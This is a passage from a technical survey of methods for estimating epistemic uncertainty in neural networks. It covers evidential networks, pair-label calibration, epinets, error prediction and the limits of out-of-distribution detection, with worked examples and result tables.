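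A later comparison by Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, includes deep evidential regression. It uses a curve that oscillates quickly at one end and is smooth but noisy at the other. The reference distribution is extended to include the randomness of training, with 20 datasets and 10 random starts for each. As the training set grew from 100 examples to 500, the average variance of the reference fell from 0.041 to 0.013, while the average variance reported by deep evidential regression rose from 0.003 to 0.013. The two averages therefore matched at 500 examples even though they had moved in opposite directions. The evidential estimate of the noise also became less accurate, with its average gap from the true value growing from 0.75 to 0.97.

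### Is retraining the right comparison?

If evidential uncertainty is only "distributional", as Liu and colleagues hold, this mismatch is expected. An evidential network has a single fixed set of weights, so its reported uncertainty doesn't include uncertainty about them. Retrained networks differ because their weights differ, so the reference distribution measures uncertainty that, on this view, the evidential method isn't meant to capture.

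This is a fair reply to the charge that the method fails at its own task, but accepting it means giving up much of what made the method attractive. Amini and colleagues present their second variance as epistemic and describe ν as a count of observations. People also use evidential uncertainty for active learning, which makes sense only if more labels would reduce it. Shen, Wornell and colleagues argue that the fixed weights cause the problem by making the reported distributional uncertainty spurious.

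The reply also does not explain why two networks trained on the same data, with equally good losses, should report different amounts of uncertainty. This instability under inner averaging is a defect whatever the reported number is supposed to mean, and it can be derived from the loss without a reference distribution.

Jürgens and colleagues conclude that evidential uncertainty is meaningful only for comparing inputs with each other. Meinert and colleagues think this is often enough. If a high reading only means that a person will review the case, its exact size matters little, and a heuristic that takes little compute and needs no out-of-distribution training data is still valuable. But because the readings have no fixed scale, users still have to check the network's errors on held-out data to decide which readings count as high.

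## Would several labels for each input solve the problem?

No loss on single labels can reward the right spread, because the chance of heads on one toss depends only on the mean of the forecaster's belief. With two tosses of the same coin, the spread matters too. If the chance of heads is θ, the chance of two heads is θ², and averaging over the belief gives

chance of two heads = average of θ² = mean² + variance.

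Dora is certain that the coin is fair, so she gives two heads a chance of 1/4, two tails 1/4, and one of each 1/2. Ben, whose belief is flat, gives each of these three results a chance of 1/3.

A loss on pairs can therefore reward both of them for honesty. Under log loss on the number of heads in two tosses, Ben expects a loss of 1.58 bits from his own forecast and 1.67 from Dora's, while Dora expects 1.50 bits from hers and 1.58 from Ben's.

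Pairs of labels don't reveal the whole belief. Someone who thinks the chance of heads is equally likely to be 21% or 79% has almost exactly the same mean and variance as Ben, so she makes almost the same forecast for two tosses. The chance of any sequence of k tosses is the average of a polynomial in θ of degree k, so it depends only on the first k moments, which are the averages of θ, θ², …, θᵏ. A loss on k labels can therefore reward getting those moments right, but nothing finer. Ben and the other forecaster first disagree noticeably at four tosses, where he gives four heads a chance of 20.0% and she gives it 19.6%.

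Unlike these forecasters, who start with beliefs, a network has to learn its forecast from frequencies. If all the training pairs come from one fair coin, two heads come up in 25% of pairs, so the network learns a variance of 0.25 − 0.5² = 0. Suppose instead that the pairs come from a bag of coins that the network can't tell apart. Half of them land heads 90% of the time, and the other half 10%. Two heads then come up in 41% of pairs, the average of 81% and 1%, so the network learns a variance of 0.41 − 0.5² = 0.16, which is the variance of the true probabilities across the coins in the bag.

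### Training a network to predict pairs

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this idea into a training method. Each training example has one input and two independent labels. The network predicts the first label, then predicts the second after seeing the first, and training minimises the log loss on the pair. They call this use of the first label "cheating". A network that knew the true probabilities would gain nothing from it, because the labels are independent. In the bag of coins, though, one head suggests a coin that favours heads, and raises the chance of another head from 50% to 82%. The variance is

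p(heads) × [p(heads after seeing heads) − p(heads)]
= 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16.

The method's guarantee requires the network to be calibrated on pairs, meaning that among inputs that receive the same prediction, each combination of two labels occurs as often as the network predicts. Johnson and colleagues prove that the variance then equals the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the true one, which gives a confidence interval. If the network predicts 50% with a variance of 0.0005, at least 95% of the coins given that prediction and variance have a true chance of heads within 10 percentage points of 50%.

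Pairs of labels on held-out inputs can correct a network that is not calibrated. If the network predicts p and the two labels are y₁ and y₂, the product (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p) averages to the squared gap between p and the true probability, because the noise in the two labels is independent. For a coin with a true probability of 0.9 and a prediction of 0.5, the product averages 0.16. The squared error on a single label is 0.25 for any coin when the prediction is 0.5, so it can't be used to estimate the gap.

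Johnson and colleagues compare this product with the stated variance on held-out pairs and widen the intervals if necessary. For yes-or-no outcomes, they prove that the adjusted intervals hold without any assumption about how the true probabilities depend on the input. They cite a 2020 result by Barber that rules out such guarantees when each input has only one label.

### Tests on images, digits and a frozen lake

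Their main experiment used CIFAR-10H, in which at least 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. The task was to predict the share of annotators who would choose each label. With so many labels per image, the researchers could compare the stated variance with the squared error of the predictions. They also made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the centre of each image. The table gives averages over eight training runs, summed over the classes.

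| Method | Stated variance | Actual squared error | Stated variance, harder task | Actual squared error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction with SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

SNGP is a network design that uses spectral normalisation, as Yoon and Kim's method does. With SNGP, pair prediction gave almost exactly the right average variance on both tasks and matched the ensemble's accuracy of 94.9%. The ensemble's variance stayed at 0.014 even though its error nearly tripled. The evidential network, which used the method of Sensoy and colleagues, estimated both the probabilities and their error poorly, so its result does not test the spread alone. All the methods trained on the same labels, but the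 methods other than pair prediction treated each pair as two separate examples.

In a second experiment, Johnson and colleagues applied the method to text. They trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π, with early digits appearing more often than later ones. The model had not learned the 2,506th digit. To measure its confidence in a statement about that digit, they divided the probability it gave the statement before "cheating" by the probability it gave after seeing the same statement as a first answer. The confidence was 0.09 for a statement that the digit was "seven" and 0.53 for a statement that it was even. These values are close to what complete ignorance of the digit would justify, since one digit in ten is a seven and half are even.

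For a calibrated model, one minus the confidence is an upper limit on the chance that the statement is false. The limit usually held in the experiment. But the confidence, which should never be above 1, could exceed 10,000 when the model sampled a malformed first answer.

In the third test, a model learned to cross a grid with a frozen lake by imitating experts. The experts could always see an unsafe patch on the lake, but the model could see it only half of the time. When the patch was hidden, filtering by confidence rejected the routes across the lake and kept the safe ones around it. This worked because the patch was in the same place for both demonstrations in a training pair. If its location had been chosen separately for each demonstration, the two routes would have been independent given the model's input, and the method would have counted the danger as aleatoric.

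### Using more than two labels

In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to any number of labels. In their example, a network gives a group of X-ray scans a 50% chance of needing a cast. This could mean that every scan is ambiguous, or that half of them clearly need a cast and half clearly don't. With one label per scan, the two cases look the same. With independent labels from two doctors, ambiguous scans produce all four combinations of yes and no equally often, while the doctors always agree on clear ones.

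A second-order prediction is higher-order calibrated if it matches the whole distribution of true probabilities among the inputs that receive it. Its stated aleatoric uncertainty then equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of those inputs, and its epistemic uncertainty measures how much their true probabilities vary around the mean.

An existing classifier can acquire this property without retraining:

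1. Divide the inputs into groups according to the classifier's predictions.
2. Collect k independent labels for each of many held-out inputs in a group.
3. Turn each set of k labels into frequencies, such as 70% cat and 30% dog.
4. Report the collection of frequencies as Q for every input in the group.

With few labels, the frequencies are crude. Two tosses of a fair coin agree half of the time and then make the outcome look certain, so the average entropy of such frequencies is 0.5 bits instead of 1. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the error from using k labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Two labels are enough if we measure aleatoric uncertainty by θ(1 − θ), because its average depends only on the first two moments of θ, but entropy needs more because it includes a logarithm.

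The guarantee can require an impractical number of held-out inputs. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the paper's formula requires about 1,000 inputs per group when there are two classes and each input has two labels. With ten classes, it requires about 8,200 inputs per group for two labels each and 12.8 million for ten. These are worst-case figures, but the paper's experiment on CIFAR-10H had only about 50 calibration images per group on average, far too few for the guarantee to apply. The estimates of aleatoric uncertainty still improved as the number of labels per image increased, including beyond two.

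The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects that people could easily identify but that were closely cropped or seen from unusual angles. Those with the highest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurry or otherwise ambiguous.

### Correcting an existing report

Pairs of labels can also correct the output of an ensemble, a Bayesian network or an evidential network. Suppose an ensemble reports a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01 for a group of images. If half of the first labels are positive and both labels are positive for 41% of the images, the corrected variance is 0.41 − 0.5² = 0.16. Hoarau's single-label test can check only the mean in each group.

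Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, work out how many pairs this takes. They add a little random noise to the reported mean and variance, which makes the relation between reports and labels smooth enough to estimate. The error in measuring calibration then shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n pairs, so halving the error takes about four times as many pairs. They prove that no method can do substantially better in this setting. Without the noise or some other restriction, the error may not shrink at all.

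For numerical outcomes, the covariance of the two labels plays the same role. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a network is calibrated on pairs, its predicted covariance equals the variance of the true means among inputs it can't distinguish. Suppose half the points in such a group are 2.9 metres away and half are 3.1, and each measurement has a noise variance of 0.04. Two independent measurements of the same point have a covariance of 0.01, which is the epistemic part.

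They also show that duplicating a single label doesn't help. A measurement's covariance with its own copy is the total variance, here 0.05, so the network would count all of the noise as epistemic uncertainty.

### Joint predictions for different inputs

A network can also predict the labels of several different inputs at once. If it is uncertain what a rare breed of dog looks like, its joint prediction should reflect that its labels for two similar photographs are likely to be both right or both wrong. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) test networks on such joint predictions in *Epistemic Neural Networks*. They prove that a network with a low log loss on individual inputs can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, while a low enough joint log loss guarantees nearly optimal decisions.

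Their method, the epinet, is a small network attached to an ordinary one. It takes in some of the larger network's internal values and z, a random number or list of numbers, and adjusts the prediction. To make a joint prediction, the user multiplies the probabilities for all the inputs at each value of z, then averages these products over many values. If half of the values give "rabbit" for both of two similar drawings and the other half give "duck" for both, the joint prediction is that the two labels will agree. The large network runs only once per input, so extra values of z add little computation.

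The spread comes from a part of the epinet that has fixed random weights, which make the epinet's output vary with z even before training. Training adjusts the other weights to fit the labels at every z, which should remove the variation where the data determine the answer. The fixed part represents prior uncertainty, and the designer chooses its form and scale. Osband and colleagues use the joint loss to assess trained networks, not to produce the spread.

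On ImageNet, the epinet had a lower joint log loss than an ensemble of 100 networks, though it had fewer parameters than two of those networks combined. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) extended these tests to shifted inputs and again found that the epinet's joint predictions were much better than an ensemble's.

A good joint score still doesn't show that the spread is the right size, because the score also rewards knowing the answer. If a coin is fair, Dora's forecast for the ordered results of two tosses has an average loss of 2 bits and Ben's has 2.08, although Ben's uncertainty was reasonable. In Johnson and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10H, an epinet's estimated variance was 0.015 when its squared error was 0.071.

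### Predicting the excess error

*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) defines epistemic uncertainty as excess error, the part of a model's expected loss that a perfect predictor would avoid. It trains a second model to predict the main model's loss on held-out examples, then subtracts an estimate of the noise. For example, if the main model predicts a distance of 3 metres when the true average measurement is 3.2 metres and the noise variance is 0.04, its expected squared error is 0.08. Subtracting the noise variance leaves 0.04, the square of the model's 0.2-metre error.

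This avoids the problem with single-label losses because the second model makes an ordinary first-order prediction of an observed loss. But single labels are not enough to estimate the noise. Lahlou and colleagues get that estimate from repeated measurements of the same input or from a known margin of error. If neither is available, they treat the whole predicted loss as epistemic, which overstates epistemic uncertainty but can still rank inputs correctly if the noise is similar everywhere.

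Lahlou and colleagues predict error directly mainly because the spread among models doesn't reveal mistakes that all the models share. They illustrate this with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of whole curves, fitted to points at the two ends of a range. Its uncertainty in the gap was too small. After they refitted it with five more points, its uncertainty was almost zero everywhere. An error predictor trained on the mistakes of the first fit gave more reasonable estimates.

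When a system keeps collecting data, it can test the main model on each new example before training on it. The errors shrink as the main model learns, so Lahlou and colleagues also give the error predictor the density of the training data around the input and the amount of disagreement there among a set of plausible models. In their experiments, the input alone was not enough for reliable estimates. These features let the stated uncertainty respond to the amount of data, unlike the standard evidential losses.

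*When Alpha Breaks* (2026) applies the method to a model that ranks stocks. It predicts how far each stock's actual rank will be from its predicted rank and subtracts an estimated noise floor. A follow-up, *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), shows that an error predictor trained on a mixture of market conditions learns the average error over the mixture. If the predicted ranks for a certain kind of stock are off by 10 percentiles in calm markets and 30 in turbulent ones, and the two conditions are equally common, the predicted error is 20 in both.

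### Is this the ignorance we wanted to measure?

Several labels for each input show how much the true probabilities vary among inputs that the network treats alike, on average over the distribution that the training data came from. A report based on this variation is faithful to error, which is a stronger property than ranking inputs correctly. But it doesn't capture the difference in uncertainty between Anna, who tossed her coin 10,000 times, and Ben.

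For a single coin, the correct variance of this kind is zero, however few tosses anyone has seen. A network trained on one pair that landed heads twice minimises its loss by predicting heads with certainty. If it is trained only on two pairs, one heads then tails and the other tails then heads, the formula gives a variance of −0.25, which is impossible. Johnson and colleagues found negative variances when their networks overfitted the small image dataset, and added a penalty to discourage them. Pair prediction therefore doesn't make loss minimisation behave like Bayesian updating. With too little training data, the network's calibration is unreliable, and its variance estimate may not reveal this.

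A shortage of data can still show up on held-out pairs. If a network has seen too few foxes to tell them from cats, it will put both in one group, and the labels in that group will reveal the mixture. The variance falls once the network learns the difference. However, you can't tell from the variance why the network has grouped the inputs together. In the frozen-lake test, more demonstrations would never reveal the hidden patch, so an active learner that sought out high variance would waste its labels there.

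The true probabilities also depend on which inputs the network receives. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) gives the example of a patient whose estimated risk changes when a doctor adds another predictor. If two doctors label the same scan and neither has seen the patient's blood test, their labels can show what the network failed to learn from the scan, but the uncertainty due to the missing blood test will look like noise.

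The guarantees also hold only on average. A group with a small variance can contain a few inputs with large errors, which might all be scans of children. The average can also change. Suppose half of the scans in the network's 50% group clearly need a cast and the other half clearly don't, so the variance is 0.25. At a ski resort where 90% of such scans need one, the correct mean would be 0.9 and the variance 0.09, but the network would still report the old values.

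An input outside the support has no weight in any of these averages. If a network trained on animals groups a photograph of a lorry with its clearest cats, it will report "cat" with almost no variance. The guarantee still holds, because no lorry could have appeared among the pairs. Ahdritz and colleagues list detecting out-of-distribution inputs as an open question for their method.

### Where second labels come from

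Many image datasets already have several annotators per example, and laboratories routinely repeat measurements to estimate error. Foglia and colleagues use data from a wind tunnel and an acoustic chamber. When a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, the larger one can generate as many sampled answers as the training requires. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting paired answers to fine-tune large language models.

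What such labels measure depends on their source. Annotators' labels show how people would label an image, so a network can match their disagreement perfectly even if most of them are wrong about what the image shows. Answers sampled from a larger model can show how well a smaller model has learned to imitate it, but not whether the larger model is right.

The labels must also be independent given the input. If the second doctor sees the first one's diagnosis and always agrees, each pair is one label and a copy, so all of the uncertainty looks epistemic.

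Some outcomes happen only once. A patient either has a heart attack within a year or does not, and no one can rerun that year. Two patients with the same recorded measurements can substitute for repeated outcomes from one patient only if the network will never see anything beyond those measurements. Their outcomes are independent given the measurements, but the patients differ in unrecorded ways that might explain their risk.

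Even where second labels are possible, they cost money that could pay for labels on new inputs. Training on a new input might help the network separate cases it now confuses, while a second label helps measure that confusion. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how to divide a budget between the two.

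## What can training data say about inputs unlike any they contain?

Extra labels improve a network's report only on the kinds of input the training data contain. In Jürgens and colleagues' simulated problem, all the inputs x lay between 0 and 0.5, and the chance of a yes was 0.5 + 0.4 sin 2πx. Suppose the same formula holds beyond 0.5 in world A, so the chance of a yes at x = 0.75 is 10%. In world B, the curve turns back up at 0.5, and that chance is 90%.

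Since no training input lies beyond 0.5, any given dataset is equally likely in both worlds. A learner sees only the dataset, so it makes the same report at x = 0.75 in both. If it predicts m, its squared error is (m − 0.1)² in world A and (m − 0.9)² in world B. For any m, at least one of these errors is 0.16 or more, even with unlimited training data.

A cautious learner could predict 50% with a stated variance of 0.16, which equals its squared error in both worlds. But there might also be a world C, where the chance stays at 50% for every x above 0.5. The squared error there is zero, so the stated variance is far too large. No evidential network, ensemble, Bayesian neural network or other method can give a prediction and variance for which the variance matches the squared error in all three worlds.

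A wide report at x = 0.75 can still be reasonable, because someone who finds all three worlds plausible should be unsure there. But her list of plausible worlds doesn't come from the data. A network's equivalent comes from its architecture, a prior (as in a Bayesian neural network), or extra training data that stand in for unfamiliar inputs.

The training data show where the inputs lie, so a network might learn from them that x = 0.75 is unlike any of the training inputs. This is the aim of out-of-distribution detection, and it is more modest than predicting the chance of a yes at 0.75. The network cannot learn that chance because the data contain no labels for x above 0.5.

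### What the architecture contributes

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ordinary ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident on inputs far from their training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each one every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on each logit changes at a constant rate, and the fastest-growing one moves further ahead of the others.

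Suppose we multiply an input by t, and the logits for cat and dog are 0.5t + 1 and 0.3t + 2. At t = 5 they are equal, so the network gives each class 50%. At t = 25 the gap is 4 and the probability of cat is 98.2%. At t = 50 it is 99.99%. Hein and colleagues show that confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction as t grows, provided that no two classes' logits have exactly the same rates of change in any region. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, doesn't prevent this, but the input must be scaled further before confidence gets as high.

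In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of functions that peak at the training examples and fade with distance. Far from all the examples, every logit is therefore close to zero and every class gets nearly the same probability. A ReLU network that fits the same labels can instead assign high probability to a single class for the same remote input.

Evidential networks built from ReLU layers have the same problem. If the output uses the exponential function, the evidence for cat in the example is 33 at t = 5 and about 730,000 at t = 25. With ReLU or softplus, it grows in proportion to t. If both logits fell as t grew, the evidence would shrink toward zero and the network would report ignorance. The training labels don't determine which of these happens. The natural posterior network avoids the problem because its evidence comes from a density, which falls with distance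 from the training data.

Other repairs also change the network or its training. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the classifier and proves that this prevents confidence in the original classes from approaching 100% far from the training data. In a ReLU network, the extra class dominates the original classes as inputs move far enough from the data.

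The theorem of Hein and colleagues requires inputs that can be arbitrarily large, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. For images, they propose making half of each training batch blurred noise. The loss pushes the network towards equal class probabilities, either on each noise image or on the most confidently classified image that a search finds close to it. This training reduced confidence on noise and on photographs from unrelated datasets.

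### Far away by what measure?

All of these repairs follow the rule that a network should be unsure when an input is far from the training data. Counting differences between pixels is a poor way to measure that distance, because shifting a photograph of a cat slightly to the left can change nearly every pixel without making the photograph any less familiar. Many detectors therefore compare features, the internal values that a network computes just before its output.

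Features have a different weakness, called feature collapse, in which a network can map a strange input to the same features as a familiar one. This can happen because a classifier is trained only to separate its own classes, not to preserve other differences. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on only the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of test images correctly. When they then showed it dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats, because dogs share the traits that distinguish cats from trucks, such as fur or a face.

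They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A standard detector based on distance to the nearest class in feature space scored 0.537 on the dogs.

If a dog and a cat have identical features, every later calculation gives the same result for both, including the logits, the Dirichlet parameters and any density, so a better formula for distance or uncertainty would not help. Shen and Wornell observed this in a posterior network with a two-dimensional latent space. The density estimate correctly gave high uncertainty in the empty parts of the space, but the encoder had placed the unfamiliar images in the same part as the familiar ones.

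Larger networks preserve more of the differences between familiar and unfamiliar images, but the improvement with size is slow. To estimate how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both kinds of image, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones to train on. The familiar images came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the unfamiliar ones from ImageNet-OOD, which contains other kinds of object. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet images, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong, because a non-linear classifier might reduce it.

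Choosing which differences matter is a separate problem. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to select the most useful directions in feature space, the distance-based detector's AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the directions that helped most with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, and the familiar data alone did not show which directions to choose.

### Uncertain about the label, or about the source?

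Many detectors use the uncertainty of the prediction instead of distance. Li and colleagues object that a familiar input can be ambiguous, and an unfamiliar one can be easy to assign to a class. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects from different classes, so a classifier's uncertainty about the label is appropriate. When the familiar images were all of this kind, the AUROC for distinguishing them from ImageNet-OOD images was only about 0.6. Classifiers' confidence was as high on pictures of striped textures as on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and detection was no better than guessing.

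A network that separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty should handle the ambiguous photographs better, but Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty disappears as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. They fitted an approximately Bayesian linear layer, on top of fixed features, to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, it became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of a single ordinary classifier.

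This result depends on the model. A linear layer on fixed features has so few parameters that enough familiar examples determine its output everywhere, even where there are no examples. If a model is flexible enough to represent both world A and world B, familiar examples would never determine which is right. Shen and Wornell describe the desired behaviour, in which the predictions of plausible models converge on familiar inputs but still differ on unfamiliar ones. They assume that the method that generates the models produces this behaviour.

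Extra training data can teach a network to flag unfamiliar inputs, but mainly those that resemble the extra examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as an "anything else" class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

In another test, training a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain on a large set of other photographs improved detection for most of the unfamiliar datasets, but not for handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of the familiar classes, which users would usually want the network to classify correctly.

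### Why not estimate how common an input is?

Density models learn a probability density over inputs without using labels. An unfamiliar input should therefore have a low density, but Nalisnick and colleagues reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that these models can give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones.

Part of the explanation is that a region of high density can contain very little probability. In 1,000 dimensions, the standard normal distribution has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all draws lie about 32 units away. A point at the exact centre would be highly unusual, yet a detector that flags low-density inputs would give it the most normal score possible.

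Density also depends on how we record the data. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then 0.1 and 0.9 have the same density. If we record x² instead, the density is nine times higher at x = 0.1 than at x = 0.9, although the inputs are the same. The ratio of the density for familiar inputs to the density for unfamiliar ones doesn't change. Li and colleagues argue that detection needs this ratio, but the training data provide only the density for familiar inputs.

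They illustrate the difference with familiar inputs from a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones from another centred on 2, both with variance 1. A density model that matches the distribution of familiar inputs exactly has an AUROC of 0.86. As the model's centre moves towards minus infinity, the model fits the familiar inputs worse and worse, but its AUROC rises to 0.92.

This improvement requires knowing which side the unfamiliar inputs lie on. If they were centred on −2, the displaced model would score 0.08 and the correct one would still score 0.86. A designer who doesn't know the side therefore gets the best worst-case result from the correct density. The example shows that a better density model can be a worse detector, but it doesn't show that a worse density model is a good choice.

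The same conflict appeared in experiments on images. Li and colleagues fitted a density to ImageNet features, then deliberately worsened the fit by replacing the measured spread of the features, step by step, with a uniform one. Each step improved detection. Normalising flows that better fitted the celebrity photographs they were trained on were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

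### When can detection be learned?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a 2022 conference paper on when any algorithm could succeed at this task. They call the task learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, approaches the best available detector for every permitted pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. The gap must shrink at a common rate across all pairs as the number of familiar examples grows.

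Learning the best way to flag unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone is impossible if every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions is permitted, because the two may overlap. Suppose that 20% of familiar photographs are blurred and 50% of unfamiliar ones are. Flagging every blurred photograph causes fewer errors than accepting it only if more than two in seven photographs are unfamiliar, and training data from the familiar source contain no information about that share.

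Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains impossible for broad classes of detectors with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how complicated the boundaries drawn by a class of classifiers can be. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning is possible. For fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable across all non-overlapping pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so meeting it helps little in practice.

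The positive results depend on restricting which distributions can occur. If the input space is bounded and there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when each of these distributions has a single detector that comes arbitrarily close to the best performance both on the familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that could accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

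*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened the negative result. Knowing that the two supports don't overlap is not enough to learn OOD detection, even if the learner can use any detector and take as many examples as the particular case requires. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs of distributions, and an input near the training examples is familiar in some pairs and unfamiliar in others.

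They also found that detection works if the learner knows that familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than a distance τ apart. The learner can then accept every input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer and fewer familiar ones as examples fill the support. If the size of the support is also limited, a single number of examples is enough for every case.

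That number can be enormous. Suppose the familiar inputs could be anywhere in a square with sides of length 1, and τ is 0.1. We can divide the square into 225 cells, each small enough that one example anywhere in it covers the whole cell. In ten dimensions, the same construction needs about 10^15 cells. This calculation is pessimistic because real data usually occupy much less of the space.

Other workable assumptions include limits on how abruptly the density of familiar inputs can change. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and the usual benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind. But the learner must be given τ or its equivalent in advance, so the two-worlds argument still holds. The gap must also exist in the space where the detector measures distance. Dogs and cats were not well separated in the features that Li and colleagues examined,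 though they may be as photographs.

### Why evidential networks detect unfamiliar inputs anyway

Evidential networks often perform well on detection benchmarks even though their spread does not measure a lack of data. Shen and Wornell explain this by comparing them with an energy-based detector that Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020. That detector starts from an ordinary classifier and calculates

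energy = −log(sum of the exponentiated logits).

Training adds a penalty to the usual log loss when a familiar input's energy is above one hand-set threshold or an unfamiliar input's energy is below another.

In an evidential network that uses the exponential function, the exponentiated logits are the Dirichlet parameters, so the energy is −log S, where S is the sum of those parameters. The penalised log loss pulls S on training inputs towards the number of classes plus 1/λ. With three classes and λ = 0.01, S is pulled towards 103, which is an energy of −4.6. A prior network is trained to give a flat distribution for unfamiliar examples, with S = 3 and an energy of −1.1. The two methods therefore train for nearly the same result, and λ serves as a threshold. Shen and Wornell conclude that the Dirichlet distribution is a computational convenience and that S is better read as an energy than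 as an amount of evidence.

Detection requires only that S be lower on unfamiliar inputs. A prior network learns this from examples of such inputs, but in methods trained without them, nothing in the loss lowers S away from the training data. S still falls, probably because features respond to patterns in the training classes, such as fur or wheels, and an image without those patterns produces weaker logits. If so, detection should fail on unfamiliar images that do have them, as it did for the dogs.

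Shen and Wornell tested the energy interpretation by training evidential networks on CIFAR-10 with λ set to 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and measuring detection on four unfamiliar datasets. They write that smaller values always improved the average AUROC, but when describing the plotted results they say only that the methods "generally benefit". With ten classes, the target for S is 20 when λ is 0.1 and 10,010 when λ is 0.0001, compared with 10 for a flat distribution. A small λ therefore allows a much larger gap in S between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It also makes the network assign more evidence to each training image, however few labels it has seen.

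They also replaced the usual loss with a squared-error loss that encourages the same behaviour without the Dirichlet framework. Detection was about as good, as we would expect if the size of S accounts for the performance.

### Do extra data or density models help?

Prior networks train on unfamiliar examples, and posterior networks estimate densities. Shen and Wornell found that neither clearly outperformed belief matching, an evidential method that uses only the penalised outer log loss. The table shows part of their results, with AUROC multiplied by 100 and mutual information as the uncertainty score. The unfamiliar images are house numbers or small photographs from Tiny ImageNet.

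| Method | Addition | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs house numbers | CIFAR-100 vs Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | None | 97.5 | 87.4 | 71.5 | 71.4 |
| Sensoy and colleagues' classifier | None | 96.2 | 86.3 | 68.7 | 73.7 |
| Reversed prior network | Unfamiliar examples | 72.6 | 74.0 | 74.8 | 61.6 |
| Posterior network | Density | 94.4 | 86.3 | 75.9 | 64.4 |
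| Natural posterior network | Density | 17.8 | 26.3 | 56.4 | 43.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the methods without additions did best or tied for second. On CIFAR-100, the reversed prior network and the posterior network were better at detecting house numbers but worse on Tiny ImageNet. Evidential networks that imitate an ensemble or a set of bootstrap models did better overall than those in the table, especially on CIFAR-100.

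A score below 50 means that the ranking is mostly reversed. With mutual information as the measure of uncertainty, the natural posterior network scored 17.8, so it was usually less uncertain about house numbers than about the photographs it had trained on. When Shen and Wornell used the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution instead, the same outputs scored 67.0. Even the ranking can therefore depend on the choice of uncertainty measure.

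The prior network scored much lower than Malinin and Gales originally reported, a gap other researchers had also found. Shen and Wornell traced the gap to batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales a network's internal values using averages over each batch of training examples. Removing these layers improved detection. The weak results in the table may therefore reflect a bad combination of architecture and training data, not a general failure of training on unfamiliar examples.

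### The case for a useful heuristic

Meinert and colleagues defend evidential methods as a heuristic, and *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* adopts them as one. In its model, the probability that a user clicks an item is the probability that they look at its position on the page times the probability that the item is attractive. The model outputs a Beta distribution for each of these two probabilities.

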